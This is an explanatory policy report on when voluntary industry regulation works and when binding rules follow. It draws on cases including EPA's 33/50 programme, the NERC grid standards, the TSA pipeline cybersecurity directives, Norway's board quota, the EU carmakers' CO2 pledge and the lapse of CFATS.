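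Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, concluded that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 was part of a trend independent of the programme, though the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters. They studied manufacturing firms from 19 industry groups that EPA had invited to join in 1991. An early study had credited the programme with the fall.

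In a 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna examined 2,034 plants belonging to 197 publicly owned companies that had joined 33/50. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments to EPA. The parent company received the public credit either way, so a plant gained little by committing. Heavier polluters were more likely to commit, but committing did not lead plants to reduce their emissions of the 17 chemicals.

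This comparison could miss a real effect because all the plants belonged to participating companies. If a company's head office ordered cuts at every plant, committed and uncommitted plants would have improved together. Vidovic and Khanna note that a 2009 study by Bi and Khanna, which also included plants whose parent companies had not joined, found a significant decline among participants. Vidovic and Khanna describe the findings of company-level studies as mixed too. Overall, 33/50 probably had little or no effect, and most of the fall in emissions would probably have happened without it.

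Wider reviews are also discouraging. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes and linked the programmes' disappointing results to weak goals. A review of case studies in *Resources* (2007) found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvement, and expressed reservations about recommending voluntary programmes where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

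Vidovic and Khanna observe that almost all American voluntary programmes lack any explicit reward or penalty. Segerson and Miceli's model suggests that such programmes will achieve little, because firms that face almost no threat of legislation will agree to little more than they were going to do anyway.

### Evidence on pressure

To test the effect of the threat itself, researchers need to compare stronger threats of regulation with weaker ones. Maxwell and colleagues treated rising membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat was growing, and found that firms responded by reducing their toxic releases.

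Pressure from campaigners may make firms less likely to join voluntary schemes. Bi and Khanna found that plants in states with more members of the Sierra Club, a large American conservation group, were less likely to join 33/50. Work by Kim and Lyon, which Vidovic and Khanna also cite, suggests this is because firms that advertise their good deeds are more likely to be accused of greenwashing where there are many campaigners. Pressure may therefore reduce pollution while keeping participation in a voluntary scheme low.

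Contact with inspectors appears to have encouraged plants to join 33/50. Bi and Khanna found that plants were more likely to join if officials had inspected them more often or penalised them under the Clean Air Act, and Gamper-Rabindran found the same. Innes and Sam (2008) quote EPA's assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", with no extra scrutiny for firms that declined and no relief for those that joined. Companies may still have hoped for relief. In a later programme, Performance Track, EPA openly offered participants less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

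Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined whether American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

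The finding about sanctions complicates the case for relying on threats. A firm that is singled out for a threat may sign up and then do little, while regular inspections of all firms seem to improve the work they do. The finding about poor compliers is more troubling for anyone who hopes to avoid legislation, because those are the firms a government most needs to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

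Inspection can strengthen a voluntary scheme, as the American nuclear power industry shows. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses reactors. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which could then carry out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had fewer companies to manage than Responsible Care did, and regulation had already softened competition between them, so the regulator may not be the only reason it succeeded.

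### Whether firms believe the threat

Political scientists use the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for the state's power to legislate if private rules fail. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, apply the idea to self-regulation by European industry. Meyer takes from their account that credibility is the main condition for such a threat to work, but also describes the European Commission's unsuccessful threat to legislate for the intermodal transport industry, which moves goods in the same container by road, rail and water. The industry did not regulate itself, even though it found the threat highly credible and public authorities had a good deal of control over the private negotiations.

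A threat can be believable and still have no effect if some firms would prefer the law. A company that already meets the proposed standard, or sells the equipment others would need to meet it, gains when talks fail. Officials should therefore ask both whether the industry expects legislation and which firms would lose from it.

The threat of law starts to weaken when work on the law stalls, for example when a bill loses its sponsor, a proposed rule disappears from the agency's agenda, or officials respond to a missed deadline by setting another. Cuts to the staff who would write and enforce the rule also weaken the threat, whatever ministers say in public. So do exemptions, because firms will do less to avoid a law that would burden them less.

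Firms' behaviour can show that the threat of law has weakened before officials admit it. Members fall behind on expensive work while still attending meetings and publishing statements. New commitments describe things the companies already do. A firm leaves, and neither the government nor its competitors respond. The trade association may call the programme complete when much of the work is unfinished. These signs are easier to spot when a pledge sets a numerical target and a deadline, as the European carmakers' pledge on carbon dioxide did.

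### When participants choose themselves

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care and 33/50, so members and non-members differed from the start. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and therefore looked dirtier than they were. Chance also affects the comparison, because a plant that has an accidental release one year will probably look better the next, and a programme that attracts heavy polluters can appear to have caused the improvement. Statistical controls help with differences that researchers can measure or that stay constant, but they don't help when a manager joins because a cleaner production line is already on order.

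Comparing members with non-members is an even poorer test of regulatory threat. Both groups face the same possible law, and if both clean up to avoid it, the comparison may show no difference. The results for Responsible Care and 33/50 are therefore evidence against those two programmes, but they do not show that threats fail.

The studies also depended on a binding rule, the requirement to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Without it, researchers would have had to rely on what firms chose to disclose, and Kim and Lyon found that companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were biased. King and Lenox thought an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A government that wants to know whether a voluntary programme works should consider making reporting compulsory from the start, even if everything else is optional. It could also invite firms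 in random order, so that those still waiting provide a fair comparison. EPA sent its first 33/50 invitations to the 600 companies with the highest releases and transfers, so the companies invited later could not serve as a fair comparison.

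## Making rules after a disaster: power grids and pipelines

The threat of a law can stay weak for decades, then become strong within days of a disaster. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia entry, describes focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. They can expose a policy failure and mobilise people to correct it. This may open a "window of opportunity", a period when officials discuss a policy intensively and might change it.

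The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described three largely separate streams: problems people want solved, proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Policy is likely to change when the three meet, and a disaster can bring them together. Birkland, who also studies these events, argues that Kingdon's original definition was too broad. Later researchers have mostly kept only the part about sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda. Birkland is also cautious about the idea that a disaster speeds up a policy by showing officials the real problem it addresses.

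Most of the time, policy hardly changes. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains this with Baumgartner and Jones's concept of a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. A voluntary regime that an agency and an industry run together can become such a monopoly, and a disaster can break it.

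To turn the attention a disaster brings into law, supporters of binding rules need a text that is already drafted, because drafting can take longer than public interest lasts. They also need a body that can run the new regime and a credible account of how voluntary action failed. Without that account, the industry can blame the disaster on one careless firm. American power companies had most of this in place before their worst blackout, while the agency responsible for pipeline security had much less when hackers struck in 2021.

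### Forty years of voluntary grid standards

Power companies in North America share a grid, so a failure at one can cut off customers of another. A company can therefore free ride by spending less on maintenance, because it keeps the savings while its neighbours share the risk.

After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the power industry developed voluntary national reliability standards. In 1968 it formed the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to work on them with regional utilities. According to Mondaq (2005), many people had been calling since the late 1990s for mandatory standards and an organisation that could punish violations. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces the regime that Congress eventually adopted back to draft bills from as early as 1998.

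On 14 August 2003 a blackout affected more than 50 million people in Ontario and the American Northeast and Midwest. First and Faugust call it the worst in US history. A joint US–Canadian task force investigated, and Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* describes the law that followed as a response to the task force's recommendation.

In November 2004, before Congress acted, NERC turned its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, according to its own list of milestones. These took effect in April 2005, when compliance was still voluntary. The change mattered because a regulator can hardly fine a company for breaking a general policy if nobody can measure compliance with it.

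The Energy Policy Act, which became law on 8 August 2005, provided for a self-regulatory "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). According to FERC, the organisation develops a standard and submits it to FERC for approval. Once the standard is approved, either body can enforce it. In July 2006 FERC gave the job to NERC, the industry's own body, which kept its role but now answered to a public regulator.

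In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had proposed, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007). The approved standards became mandatory on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC's head, Sergel, told ElectricNet (2007) that voluntary guidelines had worked very well up to a point "but they were not enough", because the industry was no stronger than its weakest link.

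Nearly four years passed between the blackout and the first enforceable standard, even though bills had already been drafted and an experienced organisation was ready to run the system. Congress took two of those years to pass the law, and setting up the system took the rest.

### A pipeline directive in three weeks

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. It did not need a new law to regulate pipelines. The 2001 act that created TSA allowed it to issue whatever regulations its work required, and a 2007 act told it to regulate pipeline security if it judged regulations appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, TSA instead relied on companies to follow its guidelines voluntarily, a choice that people in the industry had long questioned.

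TSA's pipeline guidelines stated that they imposed no requirements and that "should" meant only that TSA recommended something (National Security Archive, 2021). Critics called them unenforceable and said companies applied them unevenly. TSA could not easily have answered the critics because it did not track which companies had adopted the guidelines (Congressional Research Service, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). It had no count comparable to Environmental Defense's spreadsheet on chemical testing.

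In early May 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They hit the company's business systems, and Colonial, whose network included 5,500 miles of pipeline, stopped delivering fuel to much of the East Coast for six days.

Less than three weeks later, on 27 May, TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive for pipelines, which took effect the next day. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps organisations defend their computer systems. They also had to appoint a coordinator available to officials at any hour, assess their own security and plan how to fix any gaps.

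TSA's directive of 19 July went much further and took effect a week later. According to *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from TSA's parent department, DHS, operators had to adopt specified security measures, prepare a plan for responding to attacks, and have a third party review the design of their systems every year.

Operators soon reported problems. FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022) cites a TSA fact sheet that lists more than 380 requests to use alternatives to the measures TSA had specified. The directives covered about 100 facilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022), an average of nearly four requests per facility. The total alone does not show whether operators found the measures unworkable or just expensive. But The Record's *TSA unveils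 updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines* (2022) describes a backlash from lawmakers and experts as well as the industry.

TSA responded in December 2021 by changing the time limits for installing software updates. In July 2022 it replaced the list of measures with four results that operators had to achieve. An operator had to keep the systems that run its pipeline operating safely if hackers broke into its office network, control access to critical systems, monitor them continuously, and deal with known software flaws according to risk. Each operator could choose its own methods, but TSA had to approve its plan, and the operator had to keep testing whether the plan worked.

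The rewrite gave operators more freedom over methods, but it also gave TSA a detailed plan to check each operator against, so it did not simply weaken the rules. This is harder work for the agency, because judging 100 different plans takes inspectors longer than ticking off a fixed list of measures.

### A wider law still waiting for its rule

Congress also acted after the Colonial attack, passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on 15 March 2022. The act required CISA to write a rule under which organisations in critical sectors must report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 report calls the Colonial attack a "galvanizing event" for federal cybersecurity regulation.

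CIRCIA left open exactly who would have to report. The rule CISA proposed in April 2024 would require reports from about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, from hospitals and banks to dams and farms. It would cover most organisations above the government's size limits for small businesses, along with some smaller ones. If an organisation failed to report, CISA could ask for information and then issue a subpoena, and ignoring the subpoena could lead to court action or exclusion from federal contracts.

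CISA missed the act's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. By August 2025 the agency was already aiming for May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). CISA reopened the proposal for comment in February 2026, and a lapse in government funding that spring delayed its public meetings. In July it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November.

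In the meantime, most companies can choose whether to report. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies must currently report to CISA, although TSA's directives separately require critical pipeline operators to do so.

Many commenters on CISA's proposal asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) advised companies that they could still raise these issues with the White House during its review. Congress passed the act ten months after the attack but left the question of coverage to a later rule, which postponed the hardest argument until the fuel shortage was no longer news.

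| Duty | Event | First binding text | Duty in force | Time from event to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability standards | Blackout, 14 August 2003 | Energy Policy Act, 8 August 2005 | 18 June 2007 | 3 years 10 months |
| Pipeline incident reporting | Colonial attack, May 2021 | TSA directive, 27 May 2021 | 28 May 2021 | About 3 weeks |
| Pipeline security measures | Colonial attack, May 2021 | TSA directive, 19 July 2021 | 26 July 2021 | About 11 weeks |
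| Incident reporting across 16 sectors | Colonial attack, May 2021 | CIRCIA, 15 March 2022 | Not in force by 10 November 2026 | More than 5 years |

### Which duties can officials write quickly?

TSA issued the two pipeline directives under the same power and within eight weeks of each other, but the second needed much more revision. When TSA renewed the May directive after a year, the only substantive change was to give operators 24 hours to report an incident instead of 12. It had also adjusted the definition of an incident in December 2021. The July directive, which told companies how to protect their systems, needed an almost complete redesign within the same period.

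A reporting duty is easier to write in a hurry than a security requirement because officials need to know little about how each company works. They only have to define an incident, name a recipient and set a time limit. To specify security measures, they have to know which equipment companies use and what will happen if a company changes it. TSA could have learned this from its years of voluntary guidelines, but it had not tracked who followed them. FERC had an advantage because the industry had already been working with reliability standards for decades when the commission ruled on NERC's proposals.

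Reporting also costs each organisation much less. According to official estimates reported by the Congressional Research Service, CISA's proposed reporting rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 for each of the 316,000 organisations covered. The permanent rule that TSA proposed in 2024 to replace its pipeline and rail directives would cost $2.14 billion over ten years across some 293 operators, or about $7.3 million each. Costs vary widely between companies, but the gap between these averages is large enough to suggest that cost per firm does not explain why CISA's rule has taken so long. CISA's rule gives far more organisations a reason to object, and many of them already report to another regulator.

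Moving fast can also produce inconsistent rules. TSA, CISA and the Coast Guard are in the same department, but each has written or proposed its own cyber reporting rule since the Colonial attack. The Coast Guard wants reports "without delay", TSA's proposed rule allows 24 hours and CISA's allows 72 for most incidents. The rules also define incidents differently, and reports under the Coast Guard's rule go to a different office. Some pipeline facilities at ports could have to comply with all three, though the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how many.

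### Emergency powers and new statutes

TSA moved quickly because Congress had already given it an emergency power. If TSA's administrator decides that a directive is needed immediately to protect transport security, the agency can issue it without publishing a draft or asking for comments. The directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board ratified the May directive on 3 July 2021 and the July directive on 17 August.

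This check is limited because the board consists of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials or their representatives, so one part of the executive is reviewing another. Pipeline companies had no formal right to comment before the directives took effect, and the 380 requests for alternatives suggest that some consultation happened afterwards. By contrast, the Energy Policy Act went through Congress, and FERC reviewed each proposed standard before it became binding.

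The pipeline directives were set to expire after about a year, which forced TSA to review them. It issued the redesigned version of the July directive on 21 July 2022, five days before the original was due to lapse. The board then made later renewals easier by allowing TSA to extend the new version without another vote, provided that TSA changed only the date, recorded why the extension was necessary and told the board.

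TSA now routinely regulates pipeline cybersecurity with a power intended for emergencies. According to its list of directives, it reissued both pipeline directives in May 2025, four years after the attack. The agency had proposed a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the previous November, but had not finalized it by June 2026. That rule would cover 115 pipeline facilities and systems. Operators not covered by the directives still follow voluntary guidelines.

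The directives themselves may have contributed to the delay, because officials have less reason to hurry a permanent rule once temporary orders cover the most critical pipelines. The Congressional Research Service says the Trump administration's instructions to reduce regulatory burdens could affect the timing and scope of both TSA's and CISA's rules.

The Coast Guard instead built on the security plans that maritime operators already had to keep. It first issued guidance asking operators to include cybersecurity in those plans. Its binding rule, which took effect in July 2025, added cyber duties for the same operators without covering new categories of company. Incident reporting began at once, while operators have until July 2027 to submit full cybersecurity plans. Of the three agencies, only the Coast Guard has finished a permanent rule, probably in part because it did not have to argue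 about whom to cover.

An emergency power therefore works best when it imposes a simple duty on a small, known group of firms. A legislature that creates one in advance can limit it to reporting and require the agency to propose a permanent rule by a set date. CISA missed its deadline, however, so a date alone may not be enough.

### How much did the disasters do?

Each of these cases begins with a disaster and ends with a rule or a proposed one. Such cases are easy to find because people usually start with a law and then look for the event before it. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin say scholars commonly describe new regulatory laws as following crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples include the gas leak at Bhopal, epidemics that emerged slowly, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the food and drug law of 1906.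 If a gas leak, a gradual epidemic and a novel all count, researchers can find a crisis before almost any law.

To establish that accidents prompt legislation, researchers would need to show that laws are more likely soon after an accident than at other times. Suppose an industry has a serious accident every two years for 40 years, and Congress passes four laws on dates that have nothing to do with the accidents. A historian who studies only the laws will still find that every one came within two years of an accident, and will miss that at least 16 of the 20 accidents led to no law.

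Of the major blackouts in 1965, 1996 and 2003 listed in Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*, only the last led to a US federal law. After the 1965 blackout, the United States adopted no mandatory standards, and the industry created its voluntary system. After a western blackout in 1996, the regional industry council ran a compliance programme. A disaster can therefore strengthen a voluntary regime, and the voluntary response to 1965 may have helped to postpone a binding one. Similarly, Congress passed no general law on notifying victims after the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Predictions of what will follow the AI incidents of 2026 should take such cases into account.

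Carpenter and Sin study the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which is a good test because the disaster came late in the making of the act. In autumn 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that a company did not then need formal government approval to sell a new drug. The act passed the following year, so it looks like a response to the deaths.

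But Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the bill's predecessor in 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the legal scholar David Cavers wrote that the final legislative step came five years and a day after that first bill, and that there was seldom reason to doubt some new law would pass. The fight was over whether opponents could remove the provisions supporters considered essential. The Food and Drug Administration had been asking for a stronger law, and journalists and consumer groups were helping it press a reluctant Congress.

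On this evidence, Congress would probably have passed a law without the Elixir deaths, but they may have affected when it passed and what it contained. Congress had worked on the bill for more than four years without passing it, then passed it within a year of the deaths. The FDA's *Part II*, the agency's history of the act, lists several changes the agency had wanted since the early 1930s, including factory inspections, control of advertising and a ban on false medical claims. The list, which is incomplete, does not include approval of new drugs before sale. The deaths were a strong argument for requiring that approval, because a company had sold a lethal product without having to show anyone that it was safe.

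The grid case resembles the drug law. Supporters of mandatory standards had draft bills for five years before the blackout, and Congress passed the law two years after it, so the blackout probably led Congress to act sooner. First and Faugust attribute the act only "in part" to political pressure after the blackout. The reliability provisions were also one section of a large energy law, and Congress had other reasons to pass the rest.

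The pipeline directive is the best evidence that an event can turn voluntary guidelines into binding rules. TSA had held the necessary power for nearly two decades without issuing any mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines, but it issued one within three weeks of the attack. The administration that took office in January 2021 might have regulated pipelines eventually, but that would not explain why the directive came when it did. TSA did not need new legislation, and its main obstacle had been its own preference for voluntary guidelines.

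## Triggers and expiry dates written in advance

No law specified when TSA should use its power over pipeline security. A legislature can settle the timing before anyone knows how a voluntary regime will turn out. It can pass a conditional law, which takes effect only if firms miss a voluntary target, or use a sunset clause to give a rule an end date. The effect of both depends heavily on who has to act when the date arrives, even though they look automatic.

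### Norway's quota in reserve

Women held only 9% of Norwegian board seats in 2002, when a 40% quota first came up for debate, according to Campbell and Bohdanowicz. Parliament passed a quota in December 2003, and state-owned companies had to comply from the start of 2004. Teigen (2015) describes the law as "threat" legislation because it would bind privately owned public limited companies (the legal form a Norwegian firm needs for a stock exchange listing) only if they had not reached 40% of each sex by July 2005.

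The main employers' confederation responded with Female Future, a programme of education and networking to bring women onto boards faster, as Eurofound reported. On 1 July 2005, only 68 of Norway's 519 companies of this type (13%) met the law's requirements, and women held 16% of the board seats, according to Statistics Norway figures relayed by the blog Women in Management (2008). Nordic Labour Journal's *Norway pushes ahead with boardroom equality* puts the share of compliant companies at 17%. Compliance was so low that the difference didn't matter. A closer result would have forced the government to choose between counts and to decide whether the target applied to every company or to the average board.

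The condition also gave each company little reason to act. One firm among 519 could not stop the law from taking effect by recruiting women early, and a firm lost nothing by waiting until the law applied. A similar free-rider problem arises in Dawson and Segerson's model of threats against a whole industry.

The trigger was not fully automatic, because the government still had to decide to bring the quota into effect. By the time it did so, in late autumn 2005, a centre-left government had replaced the centre-right one that proposed the law, and ministers who disliked quotas could perhaps have put off the decision. But parliament had already agreed on the percentage and the text, with only one party voting against, so the government did not need to secure that agreement again. The quota applied to new companies from January 2006, six months after the deadline, and to all companies from 2008.

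A company that broke the quota could be refused registration, and the courts could dissolve it. DW's *New Law in Norway Gives Businesswomen a Boost* (2006) describes the new government threatening to do this. In Kjønnsforskning.no's *The secret behind Norway's gender quota success*, the researcher Terjesen credits strict enforcement for the results, although no company had yet suffered either penalty. Most companies had complied when the transition ended in December 2007, according to Eurofound's *Most companies fulfil female board representation quota* (2008). The voluntary period had raised women's share of seats by a few percentage points, and two years of a binding rule produced most of the remaining increase.

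After the quota, however, the number of public limited companies fell from about 600 to about 200, according to HRZone. Even if all the remaining companies complied, they would be only about a third of the original number. Companies change their legal form or merge for many reasons, so the quota may explain only part of the fall. But a firm that didn't need a listing could escape the rule by becoming another kind of company.

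### The carmakers' pledge

The European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised in 1998 that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 g of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from 186 g in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same figure for 2009. The European Commission approved of the pledge's clear number and date, and of its use of the EU's official test. In those respects the pledge was as precise as the Norwegian law. However, it rested on an exchange of letters, and no binding rule was set to take effect if the carmakers missed the target.

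The limit applied to the members' combined fleet, so one carmaker could fall behind without breaking any promise of its own. The interim target, which DieselNet's *EU* gives as 165–170 g by 2003, also made delay easy. Reaching 140 g meant cutting 46 g in 13 years, but the interim target required only 16–21 g of that in the first eight. Carmakers that had just met it would then have had to cut five or six grams a year instead of two or three.

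Officials were slow to admit that the pledge was failing. Several years before the deadline, a Commission source told Just Auto that European carmakers would miss the target, with an average of 145–148 g in 2008. The source wanted to remain anonymous because, although most people in the Commission knew this, it was "politically incorrect to say it". The figures were an early forecast, so they are a poor guide to the final shortfall. But the request for anonymity shows that officials who negotiate a pledge may be reluctant to announce its failure, which is a good reason to have someone else measure progress.

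*How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, says it was quite clear by 2006 that the carmakers would not keep the commitment. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), the Commission acknowledged progress towards 140 g but gave as its reason that the EU would miss a further target, 120 g by 2012, without new measures. The regulation followed in April 2009 and set a mandatory average of 130 g for new cars, to be achieved through engine technology.

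Europe therefore spent more than two years legislating after the Commission concluded that it needed a law, whereas Norway had legislated before its voluntary period began. The pledge still helped, because its numerical target and deadline made the failure hard to dispute. Transport & Environment says that recognition of the failure inspired the binding targets. The group also reports that carmakers launched new fuel-saving models in 2008, partly because regulation was coming and partly because of record oil prices and new taxes.

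Even a good measure has to be kept up to date. The official test changed after the carmakers made their promises, and the Commission had adjusted its figures by 0.7% to keep the comparison fair. The adjustment is only about 1 g on a target of 140 g, but it could decide a close result. In its report on 2008, the year in which the European carmakers were due to deliver, the European Commission (2009) dropped the adjustment, explaining that the regulation had replaced the pledges and the associations' progress no longer needed monitoring. Anyone who wants to learn from a voluntary regime should finish measuring its results, even after a law has replaced it.

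### A security programme that Congress let expire

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US federal programme that began in 2007, went in the opposite direction, from binding rules to a voluntary regime. Companies had to tell the government if they held certain dangerous chemicals above set quantities. By 2023, officials had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high risk. Those facilities had to write security plans that met 18 standards, on matters such as fencing, background checks and computer security, and inspectors were to visit every two years.

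Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for another two years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote in the Senate, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the programme's legal authority expired at the end of 27 July.

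Paul objected that compliance costs kept small firms out of the industry and that the programme duplicated others. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) summarises a GAO review that gives the second point some support. The review found some duplicate requirements in six of eight other federal programmes, but also possible gaps where the law exempted facilities. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul also predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because companies would not tear down fences they had already built.

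The American Chemistry Council, which had opposed stronger testing powers for EPA in 2005, wanted Congress to renew these rules. Its spokesman said the most immediate loss would be the government's checks of employees and contractors against the terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot run those checks themselves because they have no access to the list. Firms that have already paid for compliance may also have less to gain from a rule's expiry than firms that have not.

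When the programme lapsed, inspectors immediately lost the power to require companies to report chemicals, follow a security plan or allow inspections. CISA, which ran the programme, had completed 14,105 inspections and 108 enforcement actions between 2008 and 2023, according to its *2024 Chemical Security Seminars* (2024). In the following year it completed none of either. Enforcement actions had been rare, at fewer than one for every hundred inspections, but inspections often found security gaps. According to Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, CISA had been carrying out 160 inspections a month before the lapse, and more than a third of them identified gaps.

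Murray ran CISA's chemical security work and was asking Congress to restore it, so her estimates deserve some scrutiny. She thought CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist among the people seeking access to dangerous chemicals in the first four months. But the vetting programme had found 13 people on the watchlist in about eight years, or one about every seven months. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one in four months was a little under half. Her estimate that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals is harder to check, because facilities no longer had to report those chemicals.

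About 100 inspectors moved to ChemLock, a voluntary programme of advice and site visits that CISA had started in 2021. Murray insisted that it was no replacement, and it has since shrunk. A budget document quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, gave the end of the binding programme as one reason to cut inspectors and eliminate ChemLock. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. The lapse was not the only cause, as the agency was also making wider cuts. But officials who let a duty expire because they expect a voluntary scheme to take over should also secure money for that scheme.

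In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily. The old vetting had cost about $500,000 a year. CISA's parent department rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer had the legal framework for the old programme.

Three years after the lapse, nobody can say whether Paul was right. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effect on security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection data, but CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. Most of the evidence about what companies did after the lapse was lost because Congress had ended their duty to report.

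### A voluntary scheme on short extensions

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and each other, but does not require them to. Companies that share under its terms are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the information they share is exempt from public disclosure laws. The act also restricts how regulators may use that information.

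Congress gave the act ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and Congress restored it on 12 November until the end of January 2026. It then lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), before Congress extended it to 30 September. The stopgap law that extended EPA's fee authority also extended the act, to 11 December according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), so the protections were still in force in early December 2026.

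Few people in Washington openly want the act to end. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked in November for another ten years, and that senior Trump administration officials wanted a simple extension. The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate version had none. The obstacle is again Senator Paul, who now chairs the responsible committee. He will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on officials who press social media companies to remove posts. His dispute is largely with the agency CISA, which is separate from the act but shares its initials.

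The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that without the act companies might be less willing to share, and that the market for some security services might collapse. Companies kept sharing during the first lapse, though they had to reconsider their legal risks (Data Protection Report, 2025). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen much change, though he suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged newcomers. A permanent expiry could have very different effects, because the first lapse lasted only six weeks and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections.

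The act's text is also out of date. It does not mention AI, and its definitions do not explicitly cover the control systems that run pipelines and dams. Congress should have used the expiry date to fix this, but it has instead repeatedly extended the old text by a few months. Daniel thinks the fight over renewal has distracted people from other decisions on cybersecurity. He would prefer a medium-length extension that gives lawmakers time to update the act.

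### What happens if nobody acts

A review clause, the main alternative to a sunset, requires somebody to evaluate a law by a set date but leaves it in force in the meantime. The table compares the options by what happens when legislators do nothing.

| Device | If legislators do nothing | Who has to win a vote | Likely effect on firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional law | Duty begins if firms miss the target | Opponents of the duty | Reason to meet the target, though weak for each firm if the target is collective |
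| Sunset on a duty | Duty ends | Supporters of the duty | Reason to put off spending as the date approaches |
| Sunset on a voluntary scheme | Legal protections end | Participants and the agency | Existing members lobby for renewal and newcomers hold back |
| Review clause | Law continues | Anyone who wants a change | Stable plans, but outdated duties may survive |

The table treats a conditional law as fully automatic, but Norway's was not. If a government first has to activate the duty, supporters have to persuade it to do so.

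The case for sunset clauses is strongest in fast-moving fields such as AI, where legislators know some of their definitions and thresholds will soon be wrong. An expiry date puts the subject back on the agenda and may persuade doubtful members to vote for a law they would not accept permanently. It can also give legislators time to learn. The Congressional Research Service notes that a shorter extension of the 2015 act would let Congress see how it works alongside newer rules on reporting cyber incidents, while a longer one would give companies more certainty.

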